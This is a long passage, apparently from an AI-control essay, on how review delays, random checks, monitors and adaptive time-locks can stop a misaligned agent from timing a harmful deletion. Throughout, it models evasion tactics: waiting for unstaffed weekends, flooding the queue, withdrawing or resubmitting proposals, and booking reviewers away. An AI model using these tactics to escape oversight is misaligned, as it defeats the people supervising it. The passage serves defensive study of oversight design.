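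Patients' survival over the following four weeks rose and fell in the same pattern. From this, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in effort lowers mortality by 5.4%. Survival predicted from patients' health before admission hardly changed over the cycle, so the pattern probably isn't due to homes having sicker patients in the middle of it. In states with shorter cycles, homes increased their effort sooner, which suggests they were responding to the expected date.

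Gandhi and colleagues also built a model of the homes' decisions. It implies that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year, that inspections at fixed intervals would save 12.9% fewer, and that unpredictable ones would save 10% more with the same number of inspections. These figures come from simulations, and experiments that compare predictable with unpredictable checks test the effect more directly. The homes probably saved money when an inspection was unlikely, and they weren't trying to harm anybody. An agent with a mild tendency to cut corners could behave in much the same way.

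To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days than on other days. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after a site's monitor was retired. Since neither industry nor weather otherwise follows a six-day cycle, the calendar is the most plausible cause.

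The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on monitored days. If the company compared all of its agent's weekend deletions with its weekday ones, it could similarly find almost no difference, because a misaligned agent only has to time the few deletions that matter to it.

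Whoever controls the monitoring may not have to wait for a gap. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou studied a pollution monitor in Jersey City that people suspected had been switched off deliberately. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They also examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An agent that can edit the reviewers' rota or book their meetings could similarly create an unstaffed afternoon, so it shouldn't have either permission.

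### What makes waiting costly

Every day the agent waits, the company might discover its plan, replace the model or withdraw its permission to delete. At the 5% daily risk from the earlier examples, a plan made on Monday evening would have an 81% chance of surviving until Friday evening.

For human intruders, the risk of discovery can be much higher. Sophos reports that attackers spent a median of two days inside the networks of customers it monitors continuously, compared with five days at organisations that called it in to investigate. If the daily risk were constant, those medians would correspond to about 29% and 13% a day. Both percentages overstate the risk of discovery, because many intrusions are discovered only when the attacker strikes. Bi.Zone found that attackers stayed hidden for much longer, about 40 days on average, and the Bangladesh Bank thieves spent a year inside the bank's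 systems before striking.

An AI agent can wait more easily than an intruder because it is supposed to be there. It can do honest work until few people are watching, and there may be nothing to discover before then unless it writes down its plan or tests the security controls. This makes it more important whether the agent is replaced or loses access before it acts, though there seems to be little public data on how often either interrupts a harmful plan.

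Suppose the company replaces its model every 90 days on average and doesn't announce the dates. The chance of replacement on any given day is about 1.1%, so a four-day plan has about a 96% chance of finishing before the model is replaced. Replacement also helps only if the new model behaves differently, since a new version with the same tendency could propose the same deletion the following weekend.

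Limiting how long the agent has access is more promising. If the clean-up should take from Monday to Wednesday, the permission to delete can expire on Wednesday evening, so the agent can't wait until the weekend to use it. But somebody then has to renew the permission for every task, and busy colleagues will be tempted to grant it permanently.

Automated monitoring works as well on Sunday as on Tuesday. Without a monitor, a harmful deletion runs 28% of the time in midweek, if reviewers check 90% of the queue, and always runs at the weekend. Suppose a monitor stops 89% of harmful actions, the share that Anthropic's classifier blocked in the experiment with dangerous commands. The figures then fall to about 3% and 11%, so waiting for the weekend raises the agent's chance of success by eight percentage points instead of 72. The real improvement could be smaller, because a misaligned agent may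 find actions that the monitor tends to miss.

The monitor also has to be able to hold an action by itself, because an alert sent to an empty office on Friday evening wouldn't stop anything. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the New York Fed's queries had no effect while nobody in Dhaka answered them, but most of the payments that the software held for review were never sent. The company could let the monitor switch a suspicious deletion to default-hold until Monday. False alarms would then delay some legitimate work over the weekend, which is usually tolerable.

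### When waiting beats acting early

The agent can now either hurry before the lock starts or wait for a window with no staffed hours. Let p and h again be the chances that a prepared and a hurried action succeed without a lock. Let c be the daily risk to the plan, D the number of days until the unstaffed window, and v the share of harmful actions that an automated monitor stops. If the monitor covers only the queue, the agent does better by waiting when p(1 − c)^D(1 − v) is greater than h.

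For example, the company announces on Monday evening that the 24-hour lock will start the next morning. As before, p is 0.8, h is 0.2, c is 5%, the lock stops 90% of prepared actions in midweek, and the monitor, if there is one, stops 89%.

| Agent's choice | Chance of success without a monitor | With a monitor on the queue only | With a monitor on all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried action on Monday evening | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
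| Prepared action in midweek | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prepared action on Friday evening | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Without a monitor, the weekend gap makes the lock almost useless, because the lock lowers the agent's chance of success only from 80% to 65%. The gap also removes the agent's reason to hurry, since the daily risk would have to reach 29% before a four-day wait became no better than a hurried action. With a monitor on the queue alone, the agent does best to hurry and act before the lock starts. If the monitor also covers hurried actions, the agent goes back to waiting, with a 7% chance of success.

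Lengthening the lock to 72 hours makes waiting less attractive to the agent, as adding a monitor on the queue does. A 72-hour window over an ordinary weekend includes eight staffed hours, so the agent has to wait for a public holiday to find a window with none. If the next suitable holiday is 60 days away, waiting for it succeeds with probability 0.04 even without a monitor, and the agent does better by acting sooner. Waiting is therefore most attractive when the next unstaffed window is close, the daily risk is low and the queue has no automatic monitor. The company's original lock meets these conditions on most weekdays.

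The company could also keep the 24-hour lock and refuse new deletions whenever the next 24 hours include fewer than eight staffed hours. In a normal week, that means refusing them from Friday at 9:00 until Sunday at 17:00, a third of the week, so an honest agent couldn't submit any during Friday's working hours. A clock that counted only staffed hours would let the agent keep submitting deletions, but those submitted on Friday would wait until Monday. Either rule needs an accurate calendar of public holidays and sick days, kept up to date by someone other than the agent.

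## Whether random delays help

The weekend gap exists because the lock and the reviewers both follow a timetable that the agent can learn. The company could make the length of the delay random, so that the agent cannot know when it will end, or keep the delay fixed and have somebody check the queue at unpredictable times. Unpredictable checks can help a great deal, but a random delay usually lowers the chance that anybody finds a harmful action in time.

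### Delays of random length

Suppose people find a harmful action at a constant rate, λ, while it is pending. The probability that they find it within D hours is then 1 − e^(−λD). If λ is 0.1 per hour, they have roughly a 10% chance of finding it in each hour. Honest work waits an average of 24 hours under each of the four delays in the table.

| Delay | Chance of finding the action | Fixed delay with the same chance |
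|---|---|---|
| Always 24 hours | 91% | 24 hours |
| Anything from 12 to 36 hours, all equally likely | 89% | 22 hours |
| Exponential, with a mean of 24 hours | 71% | 12 hours |
| 4 or 44 hours, with equal probability | 66% | 11 hours |

An exponential delay gives an action the same chance of running in every hour, however long it has already waited, so short delays are the most common. To find 91% of harmful actions this way, the company would have to raise the average delay to about 100 hours.

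Random delays do worse here than a fixed delay of the same average length, because the early hours of a delay add more detections than the late ones. People find 33% of harmful actions with a delay of 4 hours, 91% with 24 hours and 99% with 44 hours. Short delays therefore lose many more detections than long delays add. Randomizing lowers the average detection rate whenever the detection curve is concave (rises ever more slowly), and the loss grows as the delays spread further apart.

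The exception is a review that needs a minimum time longer than the average delay, or sometimes slightly shorter. Suppose a specialist has to restore a backup and compare it with the files, so nobody can find the problem in the first 30 hours. With a fixed delay of 24 hours, reviewers find no harmful actions, while with an even chance of 4 or 44 hours, they find 38%. But they would find 75% with a fixed delay of 44 hours, so random delays are useful mainly to a company that can't make every action wait that long.

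### A random delay over the weekend

A weekend is an example of this exception, because no review can start before Monday at 9:00. Suppose the company adds between 0 and 72 random hours to its 24-hour lock, with every length equally likely. A deletion that enters the queue on Friday at 17:00 could run any time from Saturday at 17:00 to Tuesday at 17:00. The first 40 of those 72 hours fall before Monday's working day begins, so the deletion still has a 56% chance of running before any staffed hours. On average, the delay includes 3.6 staffed hours.

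The random delay is better than a fixed delay with the same average of 60 hours, which would end at 5:00 on Monday, before reviewers start. It is much worse than a fixed delay of 72 hours, which guarantees eight staffed hours. If reviewers start on Monday with a full day's queue of 96 actions and check them in random order, a harmful deletion runs about 69% of the time under the random delay and 20% under the fixed 72 hours. Friday at 17:00 remains the agent's best time to submit.

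A predictable rule can close the gap more easily. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim) proposes that stock exchanges process orders in batches at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, instead of one by one, so that traders have less reason to spend heavily on being a fraction of a second faster than others. The company could similarly run all deletions that have waited 24 hours in one batch, at 16:00 on working days. The agent could still choose when to submit a deletion, but it could no longer make the deletion run while the office is empty. Friday's deletion would run on Monday at 16:00, after seven staffed hours, and no other submission time in a normal week would give fewer. Some midweek deletions would have to wait almost two days.

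The company should therefore use randomness only to add time to a guaranteed minimum delay, counted in staffed hours. An agent that knows exactly when a deletion will run could time a second step to coincide with it, such as overwriting the remaining copy of a file. Adding random time makes this harder, but it also makes honest work slower and harder to schedule.

The lock should not reveal the randomly drawn delay to the agent in advance. If the deletion tool returned the scheduled time, an agent that drew a long delay could withdraw the proposal and try again. Even a secret draw gives little protection if the agent can repeat it. If the agent submits three separate proposals on Friday evening to delete the same folder, the chance that at least one runs before the reviewers return rises from 56% to 91%. The lock could prevent this by making one draw for each folder and applying it to every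 later proposal that affects the same files.

### Checks at random times

Suppose the company keeps its 24-hour lock and pays somebody to check the queue once during the 64 unstaffed hours of the weekend. If the check always happens on Saturday at 15:00, the agent can submit its deletion just afterwards, and nobody will see it before it runs on Sunday. The table gives the chance that somebody checks the queue while the deletion is pending, if the agent knows the rule and chooses the best time to submit.

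| Weekend checks | Chance of a check during the 24 hours |
|---|---|
| One, every Saturday at 15:00 | 0% |
| One, at any time between Friday 17:00 and Monday 9:00 | 38% |
| One, on Saturday at 15:00 or Sunday at 12:00, decided by a coin toss | 50% |
| Two, each at any time in that period | 61% |
| Two, on Saturday at 15:00 and Sunday at 12:00 | 100% |

With only one check, an unpredictable time is far better than a regular one. Tossing a coin between two set times works better than picking any time in the weekend, because every 24-hour period contains at least one of the two times. With two checks, the regular timetable is best because it leaves no gap longer than 22 hours between staffed hours and checks, so a deletion that has to wait 24 hours can't start and finish within a gap. Complete coverage is better than random checks, but random checks are a good option when there are too few reviewers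 for it.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits of AI agents as well as audits triggered by warning signs, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Random audits also make it harder for several agents to keep up a joint plan, because they can't be sure which interactions will be audited.

### The inspection game

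The coin toss works less well if the agent can see when the reviewer checks. If the check happens on Saturday, the agent knows that nobody will look on Sunday. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem as a game between an inspector, who has m checks to spread over n periods, and an opponent, who plans a single violation and can see every check. A check always detects a violation in the same period, which ends the game.

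*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution for m checks in n periods, where the opponent gains 1 if it succeeds and loses b if it is detected. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let s(n, m) be the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m. The inspector should check in the first period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), then apply the same formula to the remaining periods and checks. The opponent's expected gain is C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m).

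For one check over two days, both expressions equal 1/(2 + b). If the agent would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, b is 1, and the reviewer should check on Saturday with probability 1/3. The agent then has the same expected gain on either day. If it acts on Saturday, it succeeds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3, so its expected gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it waits, its expected gain is also 1/3, because it acts freely on Sunday if the reviewer checked on Saturday and does nothing otherwise. The reviewer should favour Sunday because a Saturday check leaves Sunday unprotected. With two checks over five days, the probability of a check on the first day is 31%, which is also lower than the 40% that an even spread would give.

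If the agent could not see the checks, the reviewer could choose each day with equal probability, and the agent's expected gain would fall from 1/3 to zero. Hiding past checks can therefore be as valuable as hiding future ones, so the agent should have no access to the records of who opened the queue and when.

The probabilities don't have to be secret. Von Stengel also considers an inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule, in a version of the game where a detected violation is costly for both sides. The opponent then obeys the rules while the inspector has any checks left. The company could tell everyone, including the agent, that it checks half of all weekend deletions, as long as it doesn't reveal which half.

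In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate audits under AI regulation and show that random selection can fail if the company knows the draw in advance. The auditor examines four of twelve reports, chosen at random. One simulated company reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will examine and adds five percentage points to its results in the others. When it knows which four rounds were drawn, the audits find no discrepancy. When only the auditor knows, the company no longer escapes detection every time. Burnat and Davidson stress that they chose the simulated companies' strategies themselves and did not fit them to the behaviour of real ones. Random timing also doesn't address another way to cheat in their simulation, in which the company submits so little data that the auditor can't distinguish a false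 figure from noise.

Commitment also matters because reviewers who decide how often to check may check less often when the penalty for misconduct goes up. In the simplest case, an agent is indifferent between obeying and breaking the rules when the chance of detection is 1/(1 + b). If the penalty b rises from 0.5 to 1, this chance falls from 67% to 50%, so reviewers who want to avoid unnecessary work can do fewer checks. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI oversight. A larger penalty lowers the rate of audits but doesn't change the rate of good behaviour, which depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. The company can avoid this problem by fixing the number of checks itself.

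### Random or regular checks

Dresher's inspector wants to catch one violation, but employers and regulators more often want steady good work. For them, whether to check randomly or regularly depends on what the checks are for. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality can rise or fall. Effort makes high quality more likely, but the public learns the firm's quality only through inspections, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it.

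An inspection motivates the firm less the further away it is, because the firm values later income less and its quality may change before then. Let ρ be the rate at which the motivation fades and T the time until the next inspection. The firm keeps making an effort as long as the expected value of e^(−ρT) never falls below a threshold, q, which is higher when effort is more expensive.

For example, if ρ is 0.1 a day and q is 0.5, regular inspections have to happen every 6.9 days, since the firm would otherwise slacken right after each one. Just before each inspection, the firm is then more motivated than necessary. Random inspections that are equally likely every day keep its motivation exactly at the threshold. They need to happen only once every 10 days on average, so the regulator needs almost a third fewer inspections.

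If the regulator mainly wants information, regular inspections are better, because a random one may come soon after the last, when there is little new to learn. When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best schedule can start with a period without inspections, after which the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list for random inspection. By the same logic, the company could test its backups on fixed dates, because it needs to know whether they work, and choose deletions at random to examine.

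Whether random checks work better than regular ones also depends on the task. Suppose that failing a check ends the job. If a researcher who is supposed to produce a breakthrough slacks, success comes later and the project lasts longer. The researcher will probably still be there at the next scheduled check, so regular checks are the most efficient way to discourage slacking. If an engineer who is supposed to prevent breakdowns slacks, the job is more likely to end early. A check next month is then a weak threat, because a breakdown may come first. Random checks work better for the engineer, since one could come tomorrow.

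Looking after a company's storage mostly means preventing breakdowns, which favours random checks. Their advantage is smaller if checks often miss the evidence, because a second check soon after the first is then unlikely to find anything new. Evenly spaced checks can then be better, unless neglect makes a breakdown much more likely. If the agent can tidy up just before a check, random checks are again better.

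### An agent that needs to succeed only once

Several assumptions behind these results fail for a misaligned agent that wants to delete one important folder. The firm and the engineer have something to lose every day, so a small chance of discovery can keep them honest. The agent may care little about what happens to it after the deletion. It will act whenever its chance of being stopped is below 1/(1 + b), where b is its loss from failing. If b is 0.1, as in one of the earlier examples, reviewers would have to stop 91% of harmful actions to deter it, which is impossible because they recognise only 80% of those they check. If b is 0.5, they would have to check at least 83% of harmful actions.

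With the coin toss between Saturday and Sunday, reviewers check 50% of harmful deletions and stop 40%. To be deterred by this, an agent would have to lose at least one and a half times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. Random checks still stop some attempts by an agent they can't deter, but stopping attempts and deterring them may call for different methods. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), an analysis of ticket inspections on public transport, notes that uniformed inspectors discourage fare evasion by making passengers expect a check, while plainclothes inspectors may catch more offenders but discourage fewer. The company should prefer hidden checks for an agent that can't be deterred.

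Another assumption in the models is that a later check can make up for an earlier miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three, but the 69% figure depends on the fault staying in place from year to year. A deletion without a backup is over by the second audit, so only the 32% figure applies to it.

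In the same way, an agent that needed five harmful deletions on five weekends would get all of them past the coin toss only 8% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that needed one. Repetition helps the agent if failure has no consequences. Dresher's game ends when the inspector detects a violation, but a company might cancel the deletion, assume it was a mistake and leave the agent at work. Over three weekends, an agent that kept trying would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Random checks therefore depend on the company withdrawing the agent's permission to delete after the first catch and investigating before restoring it.

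### Fish vendors and restaurants

The estimate that unpredictable inspections would save more lives in nursing homes came from a simulation, but an experiment in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections directly. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an endangered fish, during September, when it reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. They randomly chose 83 of 106 groups of vendors for inspections. Each group moves between several street markets during the week. Inspectors visited 39 of the chosen groups on a consistent schedule and 44 on days that changed from week to week. A vendor caught selling hake had to pay $200, about two weeks' earnings.

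Surveyors who posed as shoppers then tried to buy hake. Sales fell sharply during the month even where no inspectors came. Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by a further 19 percentage points. Predictable visits reduced it by only 6, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

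Vendors adapted to the predictable visits partly by moving their sales. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake in markets and on weekdays without inspections, though this comparison is weaker because the agency chose which markets to visit. Vendors also sold during visits by keeping the fish in a cooler behind the stall, or by putting fresh hake on ice and saying that it had been frozen since August, when selling it was legal. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected groups used one of these two methods.

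An earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Hiding was still rare, at roughly 3% of all vendors in the inspected groups. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and visits twice a week by only 7. This difference could easily be due to chance, but perhaps vendors who saw more inspections learned faster where the inspectors didn't look.

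According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, infrequent and unpredictable visits appeared to be the most cost-effective strategy in the trial, and the agency later made its inspections less predictable. Such visits require inspectors to be on call for longer. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency with very few inspectors does better to protect one market completely than to spread them unpredictably across all markets, which may deter nobody. A company with little time for review could likewise always check deletions of data that has no backup and leave other actions unchecked.

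The vendors wanted to stay in business and could lose two weeks' income in one visit, so they were easier to deter than an agent with nothing to lose. The way they learned is more relevant, because an agent that sees which proposals reviewers cancel, and why, could work out what reviewers look for. The company should explain enough for honest agents to correct their mistakes, but it doesn't have to describe every test reviewers apply.

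Even short notice of a check can change behaviour. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied unannounced health inspections in Los Angeles County, where several restaurants or food counters often share a hotel or food court. When an inspector visits more than one of them on the same day, the businesses inspected later can anticipate their inspections. Makofske compared each of 1,913 businesses with itself across 9,545 inspections. When a business was the only one inspected at its location that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious ones than when it was not.

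The inspectors did not choose their routes at random, but the result held when Makofske accounted for each business's previous score. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because even on days with several inspections the first business has no warning. An AI agent could react faster than kitchen staff. If it saw that a reviewer had started on the weekend queue, it could immediately withdraw a proposed harmful deletion and resubmit it later. Reviewers should be able to see withdrawn proposals and treat a withdrawal during a check as a reason to look more closely.

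Varying the reviewers may also help. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. They attribute the gap partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about, and partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit. With only two reviewers, the company can't do much with this finding, but it could occasionally ask someone from another team to check a sample.

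### Early action and floods

Random delays and random checks don't help against harmful actions that never enter the queue. The company could randomize the starting date of a lock to counter an agent that hurries to act before it begins. Suppose the agent needs five days to prepare, with the usual 5% daily risk of discovery, and knows that the lock will start in ten days. It can finish in time, and its prepared action succeeds with probability 0.62. If the lock instead has a 10% chance of starting each day, the average wait is still ten days, but the probability of success falls to 0.39 because the lock may start before the agent is ready.

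The company can't raise the daily chance much further. At 25%, preparing would succeed slightly less often than the hurried action, which succeeds 20% of the time, so the agent would act at once. A surprise lock would still be safer than any random date, because the prepared action would succeed only about 6% of the time under a surprise lock.

Delays of different lengths can help against a flood. The formula at the start assumes that reviewers' chance of finding one action doesn't depend on how many others are pending, which isn't true in a flood. If the agent submits 480 actions at once and each is delayed by exactly eight staffed hours, the reviewers check 20% of them, as before. The rest then run at the same time, leaving nothing from the flood to check the next day. If the delays are instead spread evenly between 0 and 16 staffed hours, the average is still eight, but the reviewers can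 keep checking for 16 hours. By always checking the action that will run soonest, they can check 192 actions, or 40%.

If delays were spread evenly between 8 and 24 staffed hours, reviewers could check 60% of the actions, compared with 40% under a fixed delay of 16 hours, the same average. The improvement comes from spreading the actions out, so a published pattern of delays would work as well on average. Randomness matters because it prevents the agent from choosing the delay for its harmful deletion. Reviewers who take the most urgent actions first would check every action with a delay of up to about 13 staffed hours, but only 40% of those with longer delays. The agent would therefore want a long delay, which OpenZeppelin's contract would let it request.

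None of this helps against a sustained flood of actions. If the agent submits 480 actions every day, each batch arrives before the reviewers have finished the last one, and they still check only 20% of the total, however the lock chooses the delays.

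## Whether adaptive delays help

Fixed and random delays keep running even when nobody can review an action in time. An adaptive delay lengthens, shortens or pauses according to conditions such as staffing, backlog or risk, so it can give reviewers more time when they need it. But the system that sets the delay has to measure those conditions, and a misaligned agent may be able to influence the measurements.

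### Counting only staffed hours

The simplest adaptive delay counts only the hours when reviewers are at work. Suppose the company requires eight staffed hours. A deletion that enters the queue on Tuesday at 10:00 can run on Wednesday at 10:00, as under the 24-hour lock. One that enters on Friday at 17:00 can run on Monday at 17:00, or on Tuesday at 17:00 if Monday is a holiday. Every deletion gets eight staffed hours, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for the weekend.

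A fixed lock would need 72 hours to give the same guarantee in a normal week, and it would still fail over a long weekend. With the staffed-hours clock, the average wait is about 29 hours if the agent submits deletions around the clock, only five more than under the original lock. Some deletions run sooner. One that enters at 3:00 on Wednesday can run at 17:00 the same day, because a full working day has passed. Most of the added delay falls on Friday's deletions, since those that enter during working hours wait three days. If the office closes for ten days, no deletions run until people return.

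Staffed hours are only a rough measure of attention. If one of the two reviewers is ill, eight staffed hours allow time for 48 checks instead of 96. The lock could count each reviewer's hours separately and require 16 in total, which would take two working days with only one reviewer. It should also count signed-in hours rather than scheduled ones, because a timetable doesn't show who is ill. Signed-in hours can still overstate attention, since a reviewer may spend the afternoon in a meeting.

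The clock helps against waiting but does little against flooding. If the agent submits 480 actions at once, reviewers can still check only 20% of them in eight staffed hours.

### Pausing when the queue is too long

Bitcoin developers have discussed a time-lock that responds to floods of transactions. Longer locks would help users of the Lightning Network claim their payments in time, but would also tie up their money for longer, even when there is no congestion. *Scaling Lightning Safely With Feerate-Dependent Timelocks* (jlspc, 2023) proposes locks that lengthen only when transaction fees rise sharply. High fees are a sign of congestion because users bid them up when they compete for space on the blockchain.

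Under the proposal, a lock expires only once its ordinary time has passed and fees are below a limit that the users chose in advance, for example four times the current level. The software checks the median fee rate of each block of transactions over a fixed window of consecutive blocks. The lock can expire after a window in which fewer than a set number of blocks had a median fee rate above the limit.

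One block with low fees isn't enough for the lock to expire, because the miners who assemble blocks could set those fees artificially low. In the most cautious setting, the window of blocks checked covers about 16,000 blocks, and dishonest miners with 45% of the network's computing power would have less than a 1 in 10³³ chance of making the lock expire too early. But at Bitcoin's usual pace of one block every ten minutes, that window lasts almost four months. A one-block window responds much faster, but a single dishonest miner can defeat it.

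Fees could also stay high permanently, in which case the lock would never expire. jlspc suggests preparing several versions of a transaction, with the later ones accepting higher fees. Antoine Riard replied that if the ordinary delay has already run out by the time fees fall, the two sides of a payment channel may have to race each other again, so Riard asked for a grace period in which one side can act first. Voskuil (2023) objected in the same thread that a transaction's recorded fee does not necessarily reflect real economic pressure, since a miner can, for example, pay a high fee to itself. Bitcoin Optech lists the idea among the mitigations that would need a change to Bitcoin's consensus rules, so it remains a proposal.

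Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose a similar idea for AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They recommend that an organisation set a maximum workload for each reviewer, risk level and period. It should track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't report a test of this rule, but a simple model shows when it would work.

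Suppose the company's clock counts only staffed hours and stops whenever more than 96 actions are waiting for a check. If the agent submits 480 actions at once, the clock stops for 32 staffed hours while reviewers check 384 of them, then runs for eight more while they check the rest. The harmful deletion goes through 20% of the time instead of 84%, because reviewers now check every action and miss the deletion only when they don't recognise it as harmful.

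Pausing the clock doesn't work if reviewers are permanently overloaded. If 15 actions arrive every staffed hour and reviewers can check 12, the backlog grows by three an hour, or 120 in a working week. When it passes 96 on the fifth day, the clock stops and never restarts. Unless reviewers can release approved actions, even harmless deletions they have already checked will be stuck.

The company therefore also needs to limit submissions or add reviewers. If it cuts arrivals to 11 an hour, the reviewers need 15 working days to clear a backlog of 120. If it adds a third reviewer instead, they can check 18 an hour and clear the backlog in five working days, even with 15 still arriving each hour. Of the three responses that Reid and colleagues list, only adding delay changes neither the number of arrivals nor the number of checks, so it suits a short burst of work but not a lasting overload.

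### Delays that grow with objections

Lido, a service on Ethereum, links the length of a delay to the number of people who object. Users deposit ETH and receive a token called stETH. Lido uses the ETH to help secure Ethereum in return for rewards. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software and could approve one that harms users. Lido activated dual governance in July 2025, according to its *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report*. This system lets stETH holders delay such a change and leave before it takes effect.

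Under the current rules in Lido's *Governance Stack*, every change under dual governance waits at least three days, then another 24 hours before it can run. Holders who object can lock their stETH in a special contract. If they lock more than 1% of all stETH, changes stop for between 5 and 45 days. If they lock more than 10%, the system can enter a "rage quit", in which all changes stay on hold until these holders have withdrawn from Lido.

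*Dual Governance mechanism design* (sam, pshe and colleagues, 2024) sets the delay at 5 + 40(R − 1)/9 days when R, the percentage of stETH in opposition, is between 1 and 10. At 5.5%, the delay is 25 days, and each further percentage point adds about 4.4 days. The delay also applies to changes already in the queue, so a proposer can't avoid it by submitting early.

The design has several protections against people who only want to obstruct. A five-hour cooldown follows the delay and a closing phase of up to three days. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* explains that pending changes can run during the cooldown even if opposition is still above 1%. Otherwise, anyone with slightly more than 1% could block every change indefinitely. Holders who leave through a rage quit must also wait 60 to 180 days for their ETH, and the wait grows if rage quits follow one another.

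Runtime Verification (2024), a company that checks software mathematically, reviewed the design and found that an attacker could try either to stall changes or to make a harmful change run before users have left. Using a simplified model, the company proved a limit on each attack. If there is no rage quit, the objection phase ends within a fixed time, about 48 days with the current parameters. If enough holders object within the first three days and keep their tokens locked, the change can't run until the longer delay has passed.

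The second guarantee depends on people noticing the change within three days. Lido's *Dual Governance* summarises two outside studies of the parameters, which generally support them. The game-theoretic study found that the system mostly works for obviously malicious proposals, but its conclusions were less certain for proposals with unclear consequences. It also identified a risk that holders might repeatedly start and stop their objections to delay decisions. The other study, a simulation by CollectifDAO, found that the threshold, set at 1%, would work reliably anywhere between 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range, many more holders could coordinate an attack, and above it, honest objectors often failed to reach the threshold.

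Changing one delay can also break other rules that depend on it. Lido already had an emergency committee that could pause withdrawals for a fixed time, long enough for LDO holders to approve a repair and wait out the old fixed lock. With dual governance, objections could delay the repair beyond the end of the pause, so the designers let the pause last until changes could run again. But a rage quit ends only when the objectors have withdrawn, which they can't do while withdrawals are paused. Because this could leave the system deadlocked, the design lets a separate committee run a pending change in that situation after a one-month wait.

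After the launch, an anonymous security researcher also found a flaw that could have delayed withdrawals after a rage quit. Lido's *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)* describes the flaw, which was reported on 13 July 2025. Nobody exploited it, and nikita.p (2025) announced in the same thread that the repair was live on 12 September. *What the vote is about* describes a later proposal to extend the system's emergency protection until 20 June 2027.

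In a simpler version of this idea, the company could let any colleague object to a pending deletion, which would then wait another eight staffed hours. This could bring in people who know what the files are for. It would help against waiting or flooding only if somebody noticed the harmful deletion, and the original delay would still need to count only staffed hours to cover deletions requested on Friday evening. Only people should be able to object, because an agent could otherwise use its copies to block work that conflicted with its goals.

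### When something changes at the last minute

An attacker can also wait to act until it is too late for others to respond. *ADR #5* (Potapkin, Kozin and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could have happened under Lido's earlier voting rules. A proposal needed support from 5% of all LDO tokens within 72 hours. An attacker with that many tokens could let a harmful proposal appear to fail, vote for it in the final block and carry it out in the next one. The attacker could also start several such proposals together, forcing other voters to gather votes against all of them.

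Lido responded by splitting each vote into two phases and allowing only votes against in the second. Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* acknowledges that this lets a voter do the opposite, by supporting a proposal at first, misleading the others about its chances and then switching sides to block it. Lido accepted this risk because a harmful proposal that suddenly passes would do far more damage than a routine one that fails.

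OpenZeppelin offers an adaptive version called *GovernorPreventLateQuorum*. If a vote reaches its quorum (the minimum participation for a valid result) shortly before the deadline, the contract extends the vote so that other people still have time to respond. ZKsync, a network built on top of Ethereum, uses this contract. According to ZK Nation's *Understanding the Voting Extension*, extending the vote also gives the network's Guardians, who can veto proposals, more time to review them.

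However, the extension triggers only when a vote reaches quorum, so if other voters have already reached it, a large voter can still change the result in the last minute. In an audit contest for ZKsync's contracts, CodeHawks' *GovernorPreventLateQuorum ineffective in combination with GovernorCountingFractional* (2024) reports that the protection also doesn't work with a voting method that lets people split their votes. The judges accepted the finding but rated its severity low.

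A late change to a plan is an AI agent's equivalent of a late vote. If the agent adds a folder to a pending clean-up an hour before it runs, the lock should restart the eight staffed hours for the whole clean-up. It should do the same if the agent proposes changing the backups of a folder already waiting for deletion. An honest agent that often corrects its plans would then wait longer, so it would do better to finish planning before submitting anything.

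### Holding suspicious actions for longer

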